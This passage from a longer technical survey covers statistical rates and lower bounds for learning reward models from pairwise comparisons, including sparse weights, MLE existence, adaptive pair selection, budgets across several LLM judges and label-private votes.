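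Fano's method can use candidates with different sets of features. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and scaled so that the design matrix is the identity. Give each candidate exactly k weights equal to a, and set the rest to zero. By a sparse version of the Gilbert-Varshamov bound, if k is at most d/8, we can choose N such candidates so that any two differ in at least k/2 positions, with

log N ≥ (k/8) × log(1 + d/(2k))

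Two candidates differ in at most 2k positions, so the KL divergence after n votes is at most nka²/(4σ²). Both this and the bound on log N are proportional to k. We can therefore choose a without regard to k, except inside the logarithm:

a² = (σ²/(8n)) × log(1 + d/(2k))

The KL divergence is then at most a quarter of log N. With only two candidates, a² would have to be of order 1/n. Here it can be larger by a factor of log(d/k), because the votes have to rule out so many alternatives. The squared distance between candidates is at least ka²/2, so once log N is at least 4 log 2, Fano's method gives

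minimax error in the compared gaps ≥ σ²k log(1 + d/(2k))/(128n)

With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 10 matter, and n = 10,000 comparisons, each candidate has ten nonzero weights of 0.007σ, and the lower bound is 0.00003σ². The constants are loose, so the rates are more informative. The rate is proportional to d = 1,000 without sparsity and to k log(d/k) ≈ 46 with it, so a sparse problem should need about 1/22 as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Knowing the ten features in advance would reduce the number by another factor of 4.6.

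The proof by Yao and colleagues places the candidates along the eigenvectors of the design matrix. These candidates have k nonzero weights in the eigenvector basis, but usually more in the original features unless the design matrix is diagonal. As written, the proof therefore establishes the lower bound for uncorrelated features. With correlated features, such as those from a language model, the candidates can fall outside the sparse class.

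One estimator that attains the rate fits the weights by maximum likelihood for every set of k features, then keeps the set under which the observed votes are most probable. With 1,000 features and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, so the search would take about eight billion years at a million fits per second.

The usual alternative is to minimise the log-loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The problem is then convex, so a computer can solve it quickly, and the method doesn't require knowing k. Yao and colleagues prove a rate of k log d/n for it, which is 69/n in the example instead of 46/n. Their proof assumes that no combination of features dominated by a few weights nearly cancels out across the compared pairs. Without this condition, they prove only √(k log d/n). At n = 10,000 the two rates are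 0.007 and 0.083, before constants. In their tests on language-model data, the penalty slightly improved predictions.

For sparse linear regression, Yao and colleagues cite a 2018 result that polynomial-time methods can attain the optimal rate, including the k inside the logarithm. So although this estimator uses an exhaustive search, the rate may not require one.

### Random pairs that are nearly tied

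The bounds so far take the list of pairs as given and measure the error in score gaps. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove a much more pessimistic result for a different goal. They show that a learner can need a number of comparisons that grows exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Their theorem has these conditions:

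- The pairs are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and the learner can't choose them.
- One sample size, depending only on ε, the allowed failure probability and the number of features, must be enough for every distribution of pairs.
- As the score gap shrinks to zero, the probability of a vote for the better option falls continuously to 1/2. This holds for the BTL and Thurstone models.
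- The error is the probability that the learned scores put a new pair in the wrong order, judged by the true scores and not by a new noisy vote.

The proof uses a distribution that always produces the same pair, with a score gap so small that the better option wins with probability at most 1/2 + e^(−1/ε), which is 50.0045% for ε = 0.1. Ge and colleagues conclude that finding out which option is better takes at least about e^(1/ε) votes, or 22,000 for the same ε. The two-point method gives a much larger lower bound. In the BTL model the gap is about 0.00018σ, and even after 30 million votes, any rule gets the order wrong with probability at least 1/4 for one of the two possible signs of the gap.

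The bound grows exponentially in 1/ε, regardless of the number of features. The argument proves more than the theorem states, because the gap can be smaller than e^(−1/ε). For any fixed number of votes, some gap is too small to resolve, so no finite sample size is enough for every distribution.

This is consistent with the d/n rate because the two results use different measures of error. Estimating a gap of 0.00018σ as zero gives almost no squared error, but getting its sign wrong counts as a complete failure when the goal is to order the items. For a reward model, confusing two responses of nearly equal quality usually does little harm, so squared error is often the more relevant measure.

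Ge and colleagues also show that the difficulty disappears if near-ties are rare. A polynomial number of comparisons is enough when the distribution of the pairs' features doesn't put too much probability in any small region and the noise satisfies a condition that they verify for the BTL and Thurstone models. Letting the learner choose pairs while collecting comparisons also helps.

Noise can help when estimating the weights themselves. Suppose all weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and one option in every pair is better on every feature. If judges never make mistakes, they always choose that option, whatever the weights are. With two features, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) then produce identical votes, so every estimate has a squared error of at least 1/2 for one of them, however large n is. In the BTL model, judges sometimes choose the worse option, and the learner can estimate the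 score gap from how often they do. If the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix also stays above a fixed positive value, the MLE recovers the weights with a squared error of order d/n.

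## Can an estimator reach the 1/n rate, and how many labels does that take?

For linear scores, once n is large enough, the MLE's error has the same order as the lower bounds of Li and Xu on the minimax risk, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the range of the scores. The required n depends on the number of weights, how lopsided the votes are, and how evenly the comparisons measure the weights.

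### Noise, bias and remainder

Take a single pair with n votes and σ = 1. If A wins a share p̂ of the votes, the MLE of the score gap is log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Expanding this around the true probability p gives

estimate − truth = (p̂ − p)/(p(1 − p)) + (2p − 1)(p̂ − p)²/(2p²(1 − p)²) + smaller terms

The first term is noise with mean zero and variance 1/(np(1 − p)), which is the Cramér-Rao bound. The second term has mean (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)), a bias that exaggerates the gap. With 100 votes and a true gap of 2, the noise has a typical size of 0.31 and the bias is 0.036. With 10,000 votes, they are 0.031 and 0.0004. The noise falls as 1/√n and the bias as 1/n, so nearly all the squared error soon comes from noise.

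With d weights, the MLE is the point at which all d slopes of the log-loss are zero. Li and Xu expand these d equations around the true weights θ:

MLE − θ = −H⁻¹g + bias + remainder

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the average log-loss at the true weights. Each vote contributes one mean-zero term to g. In the BTL model, H depends on the pairs and the true weights but not on the votes, so it equals the Fisher information per comparison. The noise term −H⁻¹g therefore has covariance H⁻¹/n and expected squared length tr(H⁻¹)/n, which is the Cramér-Rao bound. If the odds in every compared pair are at most B to 1, this is at most 32B times the minimax lower bound for large n, σ² tr(W⁻¹)/(8n). The MLE therefore reaches the optimal rate once the other two terms are small.

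The bias matters more when there are many weights. The estimated gap of a typical pair has a variance of order d/n, and the curvature of the logistic function turns this variance into a bias of order d/n. The noise in a single direction is only of order 1/√n. If the biases of different pairs point in the same direction, they can exceed the noise in that direction until n reaches order d².

### When the MLE does not exist

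Votes are perfectly separated if some change in the weights makes at least one recorded vote more probable and none less probable. Moving the weights further in that direction always improves the fit, so no finite weights fit best. The simplest case is unanimous votes on a single pair. In a ranking of chatbots, one that has won all its comparisons gets an infinite score.

With a linear score, separation can occur without any repeated pair. If some weights predict every vote correctly, scaling them up makes every vote more probable. Such weights always exist when the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as comparisons. If the votes are coin flips and the feature differences are in general position, the chance of separation is exactly 1/2 at n = 2d, by a counting argument that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Votes that follow real scores are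 easier to separate than coin flips.

Real data can need many more comparisons than that. In *DIAL*, a method for combining human votes with votes by language models, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted BTL scores to human votes on 20 chatbots from the website Chatbot Arena. The smallest sample size they tried that gave finite scores in every random split of the data was 800 comparisons, or about 42 for each of the 19 free scores.

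Separation has a positive probability at every n, so the expected squared error of the MLE is infinite. Li and Xu therefore bound its error with high probability and compare the result with the probability versions of their lower bounds. Cai and colleagues set the estimate to zero for datasets where the MLE might not exist. They prove that the probability of such a dataset falls exponentially in n if the set of pairs is fixed and no vote is close to certain.

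Another remedy is Firth's correction, which adds half the log-determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. For a single pair, it amounts to adding half a vote to each side. After ten unanimous votes, the estimated gap is log(10.5/0.5), or about 3.0, instead of infinity.

### How many comparisons are enough

Li and Xu prove that the MLE exists and is unique, with high probability, if

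n ≥ constant × B³ μ d^(3/2) (log M)³

where M is the number of options and μ is the coherence level, which is 1 when the comparisons measure every compared pair equally well. Under this condition the excess log-loss is at most of order Bd log M/n. An earlier analysis of logistic regression by Dmitrii Ostrovskii and Francis Bach needed n of order d².

For the total squared error in the weights, the MLE may need more comparisons to reach the optimal rate. The number depends on the effective rank r, which is tr(H⁻¹) divided by the largest eigenvalue of H⁻¹. r equals d if the comparisons measure all directions equally well, and is close to 1 if a single poorly measured direction accounts for most of the error. Ignoring logarithms and the factors B and μ, it is enough for n to be of order d^(3/2) or d²/r, whichever is larger. For the largest error in any compared gap, n of order d² is enough.

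The smallest eigenvalue of H doesn't appear in these conditions. A direction that the comparisons hardly measure makes the error large for every estimator, not just this one.

Li and Xu tested the theory on simulated votes with 50 weights. They drew a pool of 2,000 random pairs, chose 75 comparisons that make the determinant of W large, and repeated this set to increase n. One direction was poorly measured, so the pool had an effective rank of 2. For each n, they simulated 3,000 sets of votes and averaged the MLE's error over the sets where the MLE existed.

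| Comparisons | Comparisons per weight | Result for the MLE |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 | Up to 3 | It doesn't exist in most datasets |
| 150 to 450 | 3 to 9 | The error falls mainly because the remainder shrinks |
| 450 to 900 | 9 to 18 | The error falls about as fast as the bias |
| 1,650 or more | 33 or more | The error is almost equal to the Cramér-Rao bound |

For these values, d²/r is 1,250, so the theory gives the right order of magnitude. The existence condition is more conservative, since the MLE existed in nearly all datasets before n reached d^(3/2), or 354. If the comparisons measured all directions about equally well, the bias would matter much less. It would equal the noise at only about 17 comparisons, which is fewer than the number of weights.

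For a second test, Li and Xu used a survey in which employees of the University of California, Davis, chose between hypothetical flights. The model had 24 weights for price, carbon emissions, airport and non-stop service, and for how their importance varies between respondents. Li and Xu fitted it to 1,835 answers about flights to Washington and 2,202 about flights to London. They then rescaled the weights so that B was about 20 and simulated new votes. With 192 comparisons, the MLE existed in nearly every dataset, but its root-mean-square error was still well above the Cramér-Rao bound. For Washington, a minority of datasets with very large errors raised the root-mean-square error far above the median error.

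If the unspecified constant in the existence condition were 1, the factor B³d^(3/2) alone would require about 950,000 comparisons here. The theorem is useful for understanding the dependence on d, but not for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

Firth's correction did better at small n in both tests. With 50 weights, it approached the Cramér-Rao bound soon after 450 comparisons. For the Washington flights, it nearly reached the bound at 576 comparisons. Li and Xu suggest it as a more reliable default and conjecture that it is optimal from about d^(3/2) comparisons, but nobody has proved this.

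### What near-certain votes cost

The factors of B arise because lopsided votes contain little information. The table shows this effect for a single pair with σ = 1, using the variance 1/(np(1 − p)).

| Score gap | Chance that the better option wins | Votes for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance that 100 votes are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | Almost zero |
| 1 | 73% | 509 | Almost zero |
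| 3 | 95% | 2,214 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,042 | 51% |

The large-sample formula behind the third column is reliable only when unanimous votes are very unlikely. Estimating a gap of 5 takes nearly 40 times as many votes as estimating a gap of zero, so researchers who want accurate scores should mostly compare options with similar scores.

For the excess log-loss, the upper bound is of order Bd log M/n and the lower bound is of order d/(Bn), so for B = 20 they differ by a factor of 400, not counting the logarithm. This gap comes from the proofs, since the excess log-loss stops depending on the range of the scores as n grows.

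### A labelling budget

Near the true weights, the excess log-loss is approximately half the squared error weighted by the curvature H, that is, ½(MLE − θ)ᵀH(MLE − θ). The noise has covariance H⁻¹/n, so the average is

½ tr(H × H⁻¹/n) = d/(2n)

H cancels, so to first order the result doesn't depend on the pairs, the noise scale or the range of the scores. Cai and colleagues prove this formula and note that the same term underlies the Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models. In their simulation with ten items, the average excess log-loss closely followed the formula.

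Suppose a developer keeps a language model fixed and trains only a linear head on 4,096 features from its last layer. The table gives the expected excess log-loss in nats (natural-logarithm units). For scale, a prediction of 50% has a log-loss of 0.693 nats. The last column converts the excess loss into a typical error in the predicted probability for evenly matched responses.

| Comparisons n | Comparisons per weight | Excess log-loss | Typical error in the probability |
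|---|---|---|---|
| 76,300 | 19 | 0.027 | 12 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 24 | 0.020 | 10 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 244 | 0.002 | 3 percentage points |
| 2,048,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 2 percentage points |

The first row gives the size of rm-static, a dataset Yao and colleagues used that contains preferences for training reward models. Reaching 0.001 nats would take about 27 times as many comparisons.

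Ranking chatbots is much easier. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. With 129 free scores, the formula gives an excess log-loss of 0.00004 nats. Reward-model data, by contrast, typically contain a single comparison for each response, so the responses can be related to one another only through their features.

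The budget rests on several assumptions:

- The features are fixed, and the BTL model with a linear score is correct.
- The votes are independent, and new pairs come from the same distribution as those in the data.
- The set of possible pairs is finite, and no preference probability is too close to 0 or 1.
- The number of weights stays fixed while n grows.

The last assumption is the most doubtful at 100,000 comparisons. For 4,096 weights, d^(3/2) is 262,144 and d² is about 17 million, so Li and Xu's theorems don't guarantee that the bias and remainder are small. Although 33 comparisons per weight were enough in their simulation, it had only 50 weights. The figures in the first two rows are therefore probably too low.

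A developer can also reduce the number of weights. Cai and colleagues show that restricting the scores to k free parameters lowers the expected excess log-loss if the restriction itself adds less than (d − k)/(2n), a threshold that shrinks as n grows. At 100,000 comparisons, cutting 4,096 features to 410 helps if leaving out the rest adds less than about 0.018 nats.

### Tests on language-model data

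Yao and colleagues tested whether the ℓ1 penalty for sparse weights helps real reward models. They used two datasets, rm-static, which has machine-written responses, and SHP, which has human-written ones. They trained all the parameters of three small language models, with and without the penalty on the last layer. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs in which the model scored the chosen response higher.

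| Language model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The figures are averages over five runs, or three for the largest model. The gains of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points are consistent but small. They also somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because the table reports results for the penalty strength with the highest average accuracy.

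In another test, Yao and colleagues froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only a linear head on its 2,048 features, with a penalty strength of 0.5/√n instead of a tuned one. Accuracy improved by at least 3%. This setting is closer to the theory, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of sparsity. At 800 comparisons, there are fewer comparisons than weights, so some choice of weights almost certainly predicts every comparison correctly, in which case the MLE doesn't exist. Other kinds of regularisation might have helped as much.

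On rm-static, the penalised head used about 92 features (4.5%) at 800 comparisons and about 154 (7.5%) at 3,200. The number was still growing with n, so the test doesn't establish that a small fixed set of features determines the votes. These accuracies also don't show how fast the error in the scores falls.

### Fully trained networks

The formula d/(2n) fails when developers train the whole language model. For a billion parameters and 76,300 comparisons, it gives an excess log-loss of about 6,600 nats, although predicting 50% for every pair has an excess log-loss of at most 0.69 nats. Llama-3.2-1B has about that many parameters, and it still predicted two-thirds of the held-out votes correctly. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor measure of how many comparisons such a model needs.

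Sun and colleagues study an intermediate case. The features are fixed, but the score is an unknown smooth function of them, which a neural network learns from comparisons. Their measure of error is the KL divergence between the true and predicted vote probabilities, truncated so that one badly wrong prediction can't make it infinite. Up to logarithms, they prove an upper bound of order

n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β + d))

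Here d is the number of features, β measures the smoothness of the true function, and α is larger when near-certain votes are rarer. The exponent is always closer to zero than the linear model's −1. With α = 1 and β = 2, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons for 10 features. For 4,096 features it takes 2^1025 times as many, so the bound is useless at that size.

This is an upper bound, and a network may learn much faster if the true score has a simple structure. With α = 1, the exponent equals the standard minimax exponent for estimating a smooth function of d variables, so a faster guarantee would need stronger assumptions about the true score than smoothness. The theorem also requires training to come close to the lowest possible loss, which is hard to verify for a neural network.

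*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recovers the usual rate for nonlinear reward models. It bounds the parameter error by a term of order √(d/n), where d is now the number of trained parameters, so the squared error is of order d/n. An earlier bound by Banghua Zhu and colleagues included a constant term that did not shrink as n grew.

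Their theorem assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true reward exactly, that the reward is a smooth function of the parameters, and that the parameters lie within a small radius, which shrinks as d grows. Its most demanding condition is that a certain d × d matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue. This matrix is like W, but with the gradients of the score gaps in place of the feature differences. Each comparison adds at most one to its rank, so the condition fails whenever there are fewer comparisons than trained parameters. Training all the parameters of a billion-parameter model would need at least a billion comparisons. The theorem therefore suits fine-tuning a small number of parameters better than training a whole language model.

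The lower bounds also apply to fully trained networks whenever the true score could be any linear function of known features within the cap. If such a network needs fewer comparisons than the bounds require, the true scores must be easier to learn than the worst case.

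## Do adaptive questions, several judges or private labels change the bound?

The lower bounds so far assume that an experimenter fixes the list of pairs in advance, that every comparison costs the same, and that the learner sees each vote as the judge cast it. Real data collection often breaks these assumptions, which affects how much information each judgement provides. Assouad's lemma still applies after small changes to the proof, and the minimax squared error still falls as 1/n.

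### Questions that depend on earlier answers

If the learner reads each vote before choosing the next pair, the votes are no longer independent, so we can't simply add up the KL divergences of a fixed list of comparisons.

The chain rule for KL divergence solves this problem. The probability of a whole record is a product with two factors per question: the probability that the learner chooses that pair, given the record so far, and the probability of the vote, given the pair. The learner doesn't know the true scores, so the probability of choosing a pair is the same under both candidates and cancels in the likelihood ratio. Only the votes remain:

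KL(P‖Q) = sum over pairs of (expected number of comparisons under P) × (KL divergence of one vote)

The expected numbers of comparisons still add up to n, but they depend on the true scores. A learner might compare a pair 50 times at one corner of the cube and 500 times at its neighbour. To handle this, *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* compares the mixtures over opposite faces of the cube for each direction, as in the stronger form of Assouad's lemma, and bounds the KL divergence between them using the count averaged over all corners. These averages also add up to n.

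Now apply this to d unrelated pairs with gaps of ±t, where m_i is the average number of comparisons on pair i. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance in direction i is at most (t/2)√m_i. The expected number of wrong signs is therefore at least

½ × sum over i of [1 − (t/2)√m_i] ≥ (d/2) × [1 − (t/2)√(n/d)]

The second step holds because the sum of the square roots is largest when all the m_i are equal. With t = √(d/n), at least a quarter of the signs are wrong on average, and the floor is d²/(4n), the same as for a fixed, equal split. Learners who move comparisons to some pairs lose at least as much on the others as they gain on those.

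The van Trees inequality gives a better constant. Assouad's lemma draws the truth from the corners of a box and counts wrong signs, whereas the van Trees inequality draws it from a smooth prior and bounds the squared error directly. For one parameter, it reads

average squared error ≥ 1/(average Fisher information of the data + Fisher information of the prior)

Adaptive choices add no Fisher information, because their probabilities don't depend on the parameter once the earlier votes are known. Each vote has Fisher information of at most 1/4 about its score gap. A suitable prior on gaps between −r and r has Fisher information π²/r². Adding the d pairs gives

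minimax risk ≥ d²/(n/4 + π²d/r²)

For ten pairs, 1,000 comparisons and r = 1, the bound is 0.29, compared with 0.025 from Assouad's lemma and about 0.4 for the MLE on evenly matched pairs. For large n, the bound approaches 4d²/n, which is the MLE's error when the comparisons are split equally in advance among evenly matched pairs, so choosing questions based on earlier votes can't improve on that error.

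Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, apply the van Trees inequality to surveys in which each respondent picks one option from a short menu. The unknowns are the shares of people who would choose each of m options from the full list. After each answer, the method looks for a menu with a large expected information gain, multiplied by the chance that the respondent answers at all. If every share is at least a, the average squared error after n answers is at least

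(m − 1)²/(4(m − 1)n/a² + J)

where J measures the information in the prior. With ten options, a = 0.05 and 1,000 answers, this is about 0.000006 if J is negligible. By comparison, if all 1,000 respondents chose from the full list and the options were equally popular, the observed shares would have a total squared error of 0.0009. The bound is loose because the proof treats every answer as highly informative about all the options at once. It also holds for every way of choosing menus, so it can't show that one way is better than another.

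### Which pairs are worth a vote?

Developers can rarely wait for each vote before choosing the next pair. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) study a developer who has many prompts with several responses each and picks all n pairs before any judge votes. The features and the weights are vectors of length at most 1. For each prompt, the developer then picks the response with the highest estimated score. The loss is the simple regret, which is the largest gap on any prompt between the true score of the best response and that of the one picked.

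The lower bound comes from a cube of weights. Every weight is √(d/n) or −√(d/n), and the available responses have features ±1/√d in every combination, so the best response matches the sign of every weight. Flipping one weight changes the score gap of any pair by at most 4/√n. A change of g in the gap adds at most g²/8 to the KL divergence, so n votes add up to at most 2, whichever pairs the learner chooses. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, each sign is then wrong with probability at least e⁻²/4, or 3.4%, on average over the corners. Each wrong sign costs a regret of 2/√n, which gives

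worst-case regret ≥ 0.068 d/√n

This requires n ≥ d² so that the weights have length at most 1. Scheid and colleagues publish the smaller constant e⁻⁵/4, or about 0.0017, because they use a looser bound on the KL divergence. The regret falls as 1/√n because it measures the error itself instead of its square.

Scheid and colleagues choose the pairs by optimal design, which picks the proportions that maximise the determinant of the design matrix W. A theorem of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz shows that these proportions also minimise the largest value of qᵀW⁻¹q over all candidate pairs, and that the minimum is d. The coherence level is then 1. At most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs are needed, however many candidates there are, which is 5,050 pairs for 100 features.

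The resulting regret is of order d/√n up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound also holds for learners who read the votes as they arrive, so adaptive choice can improve the worst case by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor. But that constant could be large. With 100 features, the proven upper bound stays above 2, the largest possible regret, until n is about 33 million.

Under this theory, two excellent responses that are nearly alike are a poor choice for a vote. Their feature difference q is small, so the vote provides little information about any weight. This is consistent with the earlier advice to compare options with similar scores, because a comparison adds p(1 − p)qqᵀ to the Fisher information, and that term is largest when the scores are close and the features are far apart. In this setting no score gap exceeds 2, so p(1 − p) varies by a factor of at most 2.4, and the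 feature difference usually matters more.

Good design also requires access to the right pairs. Scheid and colleagues give an example in which prompts arrive one at a time and the learner can only ask about the current one. The responses to every prompt but the last differ only in a feature that has no effect on the score. Only the last prompt's two responses differ in the feature that affects the score, and their scores are 1 and −1. The learner gets one useful vote, which is wrong 12% of the time, so the expected regret is at least 0.24 however large n is.

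### Several judges with different prices

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, which differ in price and reliability. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* studies how to divide a fixed budget among them. The judges give numerical scores instead of comparisons, so the paper does not use the BTL model.

The learner has d responses to score. Judge j charges c_j for each score. Judge j's scores for response k have mean s_k, the true score, and a variance σ²_kj that the learner doesn't know. All scores are independent and lie on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4.

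If we spend an amount x on response k and judge j, we get x/c_j scores, and their average has variance c_jσ²_kj/x. The best judge for that response is therefore the one with the smallest product of price and variance. A judge that costs a tenth as much as another and has four times the variance is the better buy. Let v_k be the smallest product for response k. Dividing the budget to minimise the total squared error means spending on each response in proportion to √v_k, and the error is then

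A/budget, where A = (√v₁ + … + √v_d)²

Suppose nine responses are easy to judge, with v = 0.01, and one is hard, with v = 1. Then A is 3.6, and the best plan spends just over half the budget on the hard response. An equal split has an error of 10.9/budget, three times that of the best plan.

The same square-root rule shows how much adaptive choice can reduce the error with comparisons. If half of the pairs are evenly matched and half have a score gap of 3, splitting the votes equally gives a large-sample error of 13.1d²/n. The best split gives 11.2d²/n, which is 14% lower.

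Theorem 5.2 of the paper shows that no other method can do much better. For any true scores s and a large enough budget, every estimator has an expected error of at least

C × √(A/budget)

at some score vector within distance √(A/(16 × budget)) of s. Here the error is the square root of the total squared error, and C is a universal constant. The theorem requires that the noise be small compared with the distance from each score to the ends of the scale. The bound is local, meaning that it holds near every allowed score vector and not just near the hardest one. The paper also proves it for other ways of combining the errors. For the largest error in any score, for example, A becomes v₁ + … + v_d.

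The proof uses a box centred at s. Its half-side for response k is a quarter of the standard error that the best plan would achieve for that response, so hard responses get longer sides. At each corner, the judges' scores follow beta distributions, which suit a bounded scale. The proof keeps their variances the same at every corner so that a learner can't infer the signs from the noise level. By the chain rule with expected counts, a learner can make one sign easier to determine only by spending money that would have helped with the others. The budget limits a weighted average of the KL divergences across the directions, and convexity then gives a lower bound on the weighted number of wrong signs.

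A two-stage method gives the matching upper bound. It first has every judge score every response a few times to estimate the variances, and adds a safety margin to the estimates so that no judge looks perfectly reliable by chance. It then allocates the rest of the budget according to the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most √(2A log(4d/δ)/budget) plus terms that shrink faster. Having to estimate the variances therefore doesn't change the leading term of the error, and the upper and lower bounds differ by constants and a logarithm.

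A separate theorem in the paper shows how the error must grow if a failure has to be very unlikely. That growth depends on a smaller quantity than A. With one judge, normal noise of standard deviation σ, unit costs and an equal split, the error is at most

(σ/√budget) × (d + √(2d log(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 responses and δ of one in a million, the confidence term adds 53 to the 100 from ordinary error. High confidence is therefore cheaper than multiplying A by log(1/δ) would suggest.

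In simulations with 1,000 responses and ten judges, the two-stage method had smaller errors than an equal split and approached the best plan for known variances as the budget grew. The adaptive method again did better in a second test, which used real scores from three language models (Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 and Qwen) on the HelpSteer2 dataset. But the errors levelled off above zero, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus scores used as the truth. This happened even though the test kept only responses for which the three judges' most common scores agreed. The 1/n rate depends on unbiased judges, and buying more scores doesn't remove bias. The real-data test also gave all the judges the same price, so only the simulations tested the trade-off between price and quality.

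### Votes that judges keep private

A vote can reveal a person's politics, health or taste. Label differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single vote. In its local form, each judge randomises the vote before sending it. For any two true votes y and y′ and any set S of possible reports, the reporting rule must satisfy

P(report in S | true vote y) ≤ e^ε × P(report in S | true vote y′)

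A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and ε = 0 makes the report useless. The standard rule is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. The judge reports the true vote with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite vote otherwise.

If A wins a true vote with probability p, A wins a reported vote with probability

½ + κ(p − ½), where κ = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

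Randomisation moves every probability towards 1/2. This multiplies the total variation distance between two candidate distributions for one vote by κ. For small score gaps, it multiplies the KL divergence by about κ², because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between the probabilities. So n private votes give about as much information as κ²n ordinary ones. For small ε, κ is about ε/2, so the effective sample size is about ε²n/4.

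The table shows how many votes an evenly matched pair then needs for a standard error of 0.1 in the score gap (with σ = 1).

| Privacy ε | Chance that the report is true | Effective share of votes, κ² | Votes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 100% | 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.58 | 690 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.21 | 1,870 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.060 | 6,670 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 160,000 |

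The random flips increase the number of votes needed even more for lopsided pairs. At a score gap of 3, the worse option wins only 5% of true votes, and these rare upsets are hard to distinguish from the flips. With ε = 1, the pair needs about 47,000 votes instead of 2,200, which is 21 times as many, compared with 4.7 times as many for an evenly matched pair.

Other reporting rules can't avoid an increase in error of this order. John Duchi, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright proved in 2013 that, under any rule with privacy ε, the KL divergence between two possible distributions of a report is at most 4(e^ε − 1)² times the squared TV distance between the corresponding distributions of the original vote. Applying this inequality to neighbours in the ordinary Assouad's lemma gives the private version. For d unrelated pairs, it gives a lower bound of d²/(8(e^ε − 1)²n) on the total squared error.

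Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, prove such bounds for linear scores. They use a private version of Fano's method for the squared error in the compared gaps, which is at least of order

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n)

The first term is the lower bound without privacy, and the second comes from the privacy requirement. For the squared error in the weights, the private Assouad lemma gives a bound larger by a factor of d if the features have bounded length.

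Their estimator attains the rate for the compared gaps when the range of scores is fixed. Ordinary maximum likelihood is awkward to fit to the flipped votes because the log-loss may not be convex when ε is small, so Chowdhury and colleagues change the loss. If q is the probability of a true report, they count each reported vote for A as q votes for A and −(1 − q) votes for B. The flips then cancel on average and leave 2q − 1 times the ordinary log-loss, which is convex for every ε above zero.

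Privacy adds much less error in the central model, where a trusted organisation sees the true votes and protects only the published estimate. The additional error is then of order 1/(εn), times a power of d. The ordinary error falls more slowly, as 1/√n, so with enough votes the additional error is almost none of the total. With local privacy, the additional error also falls as 1/√n, so it remains a fixed proportion of the total.

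### From private scores to a private policy

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, bound the suboptimality gap of a policy trained on private votes. The policy's value is its expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which also generated the compared responses. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by a constant β. For linear scores and large n, the worst-case gap is at least of order

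βC*d/((e^ε − 1)²n)

up to logarithms. C* limits how much more often the best policy gives any response than the reference policy does.

The proof assigns a sign to each of many prompts, and the sign determines which response has the higher score. The suboptimality gap is proportional to the KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one, averaged over the prompts, so each wrong sign adds to the loss. The inequality of Duchi and colleagues shows that sign vectors differing at only one prompt are hard to tell apart, and the private Assouad lemma adds up the losses across prompts.

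Wu and colleagues also give an algorithm whose gap depends on n and ε in the same way as the lower bound when ε is at most 1. For weaker privacy, the lower bound becomes too small. At ε = 4, it divides the error by about 2,900n, although n private votes can't carry more information than n ordinary ones. The bound of Chowdhury and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the ordinary d/n term.

Wu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful responses. The table adds the effective number of comparisons, κ²n.

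| Training | Effective comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers only | None | 53.8% |
| Private votes, ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private votes, ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Private votes, ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation, no privacy | 38,821 | 70.4% |

The win rates rise with ε, as the theory predicts. With 2,313 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the results for ε = 0.1 and 0.5 are hard to distinguish from no preference training. The last row uses a different training method, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, and Wu and colleagues don't report running their own algorithm without privacy. The ten-point gap between the last two rows therefore can't be attributed to privacy alone.

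## What does error in the scores cost the policy trained on them?

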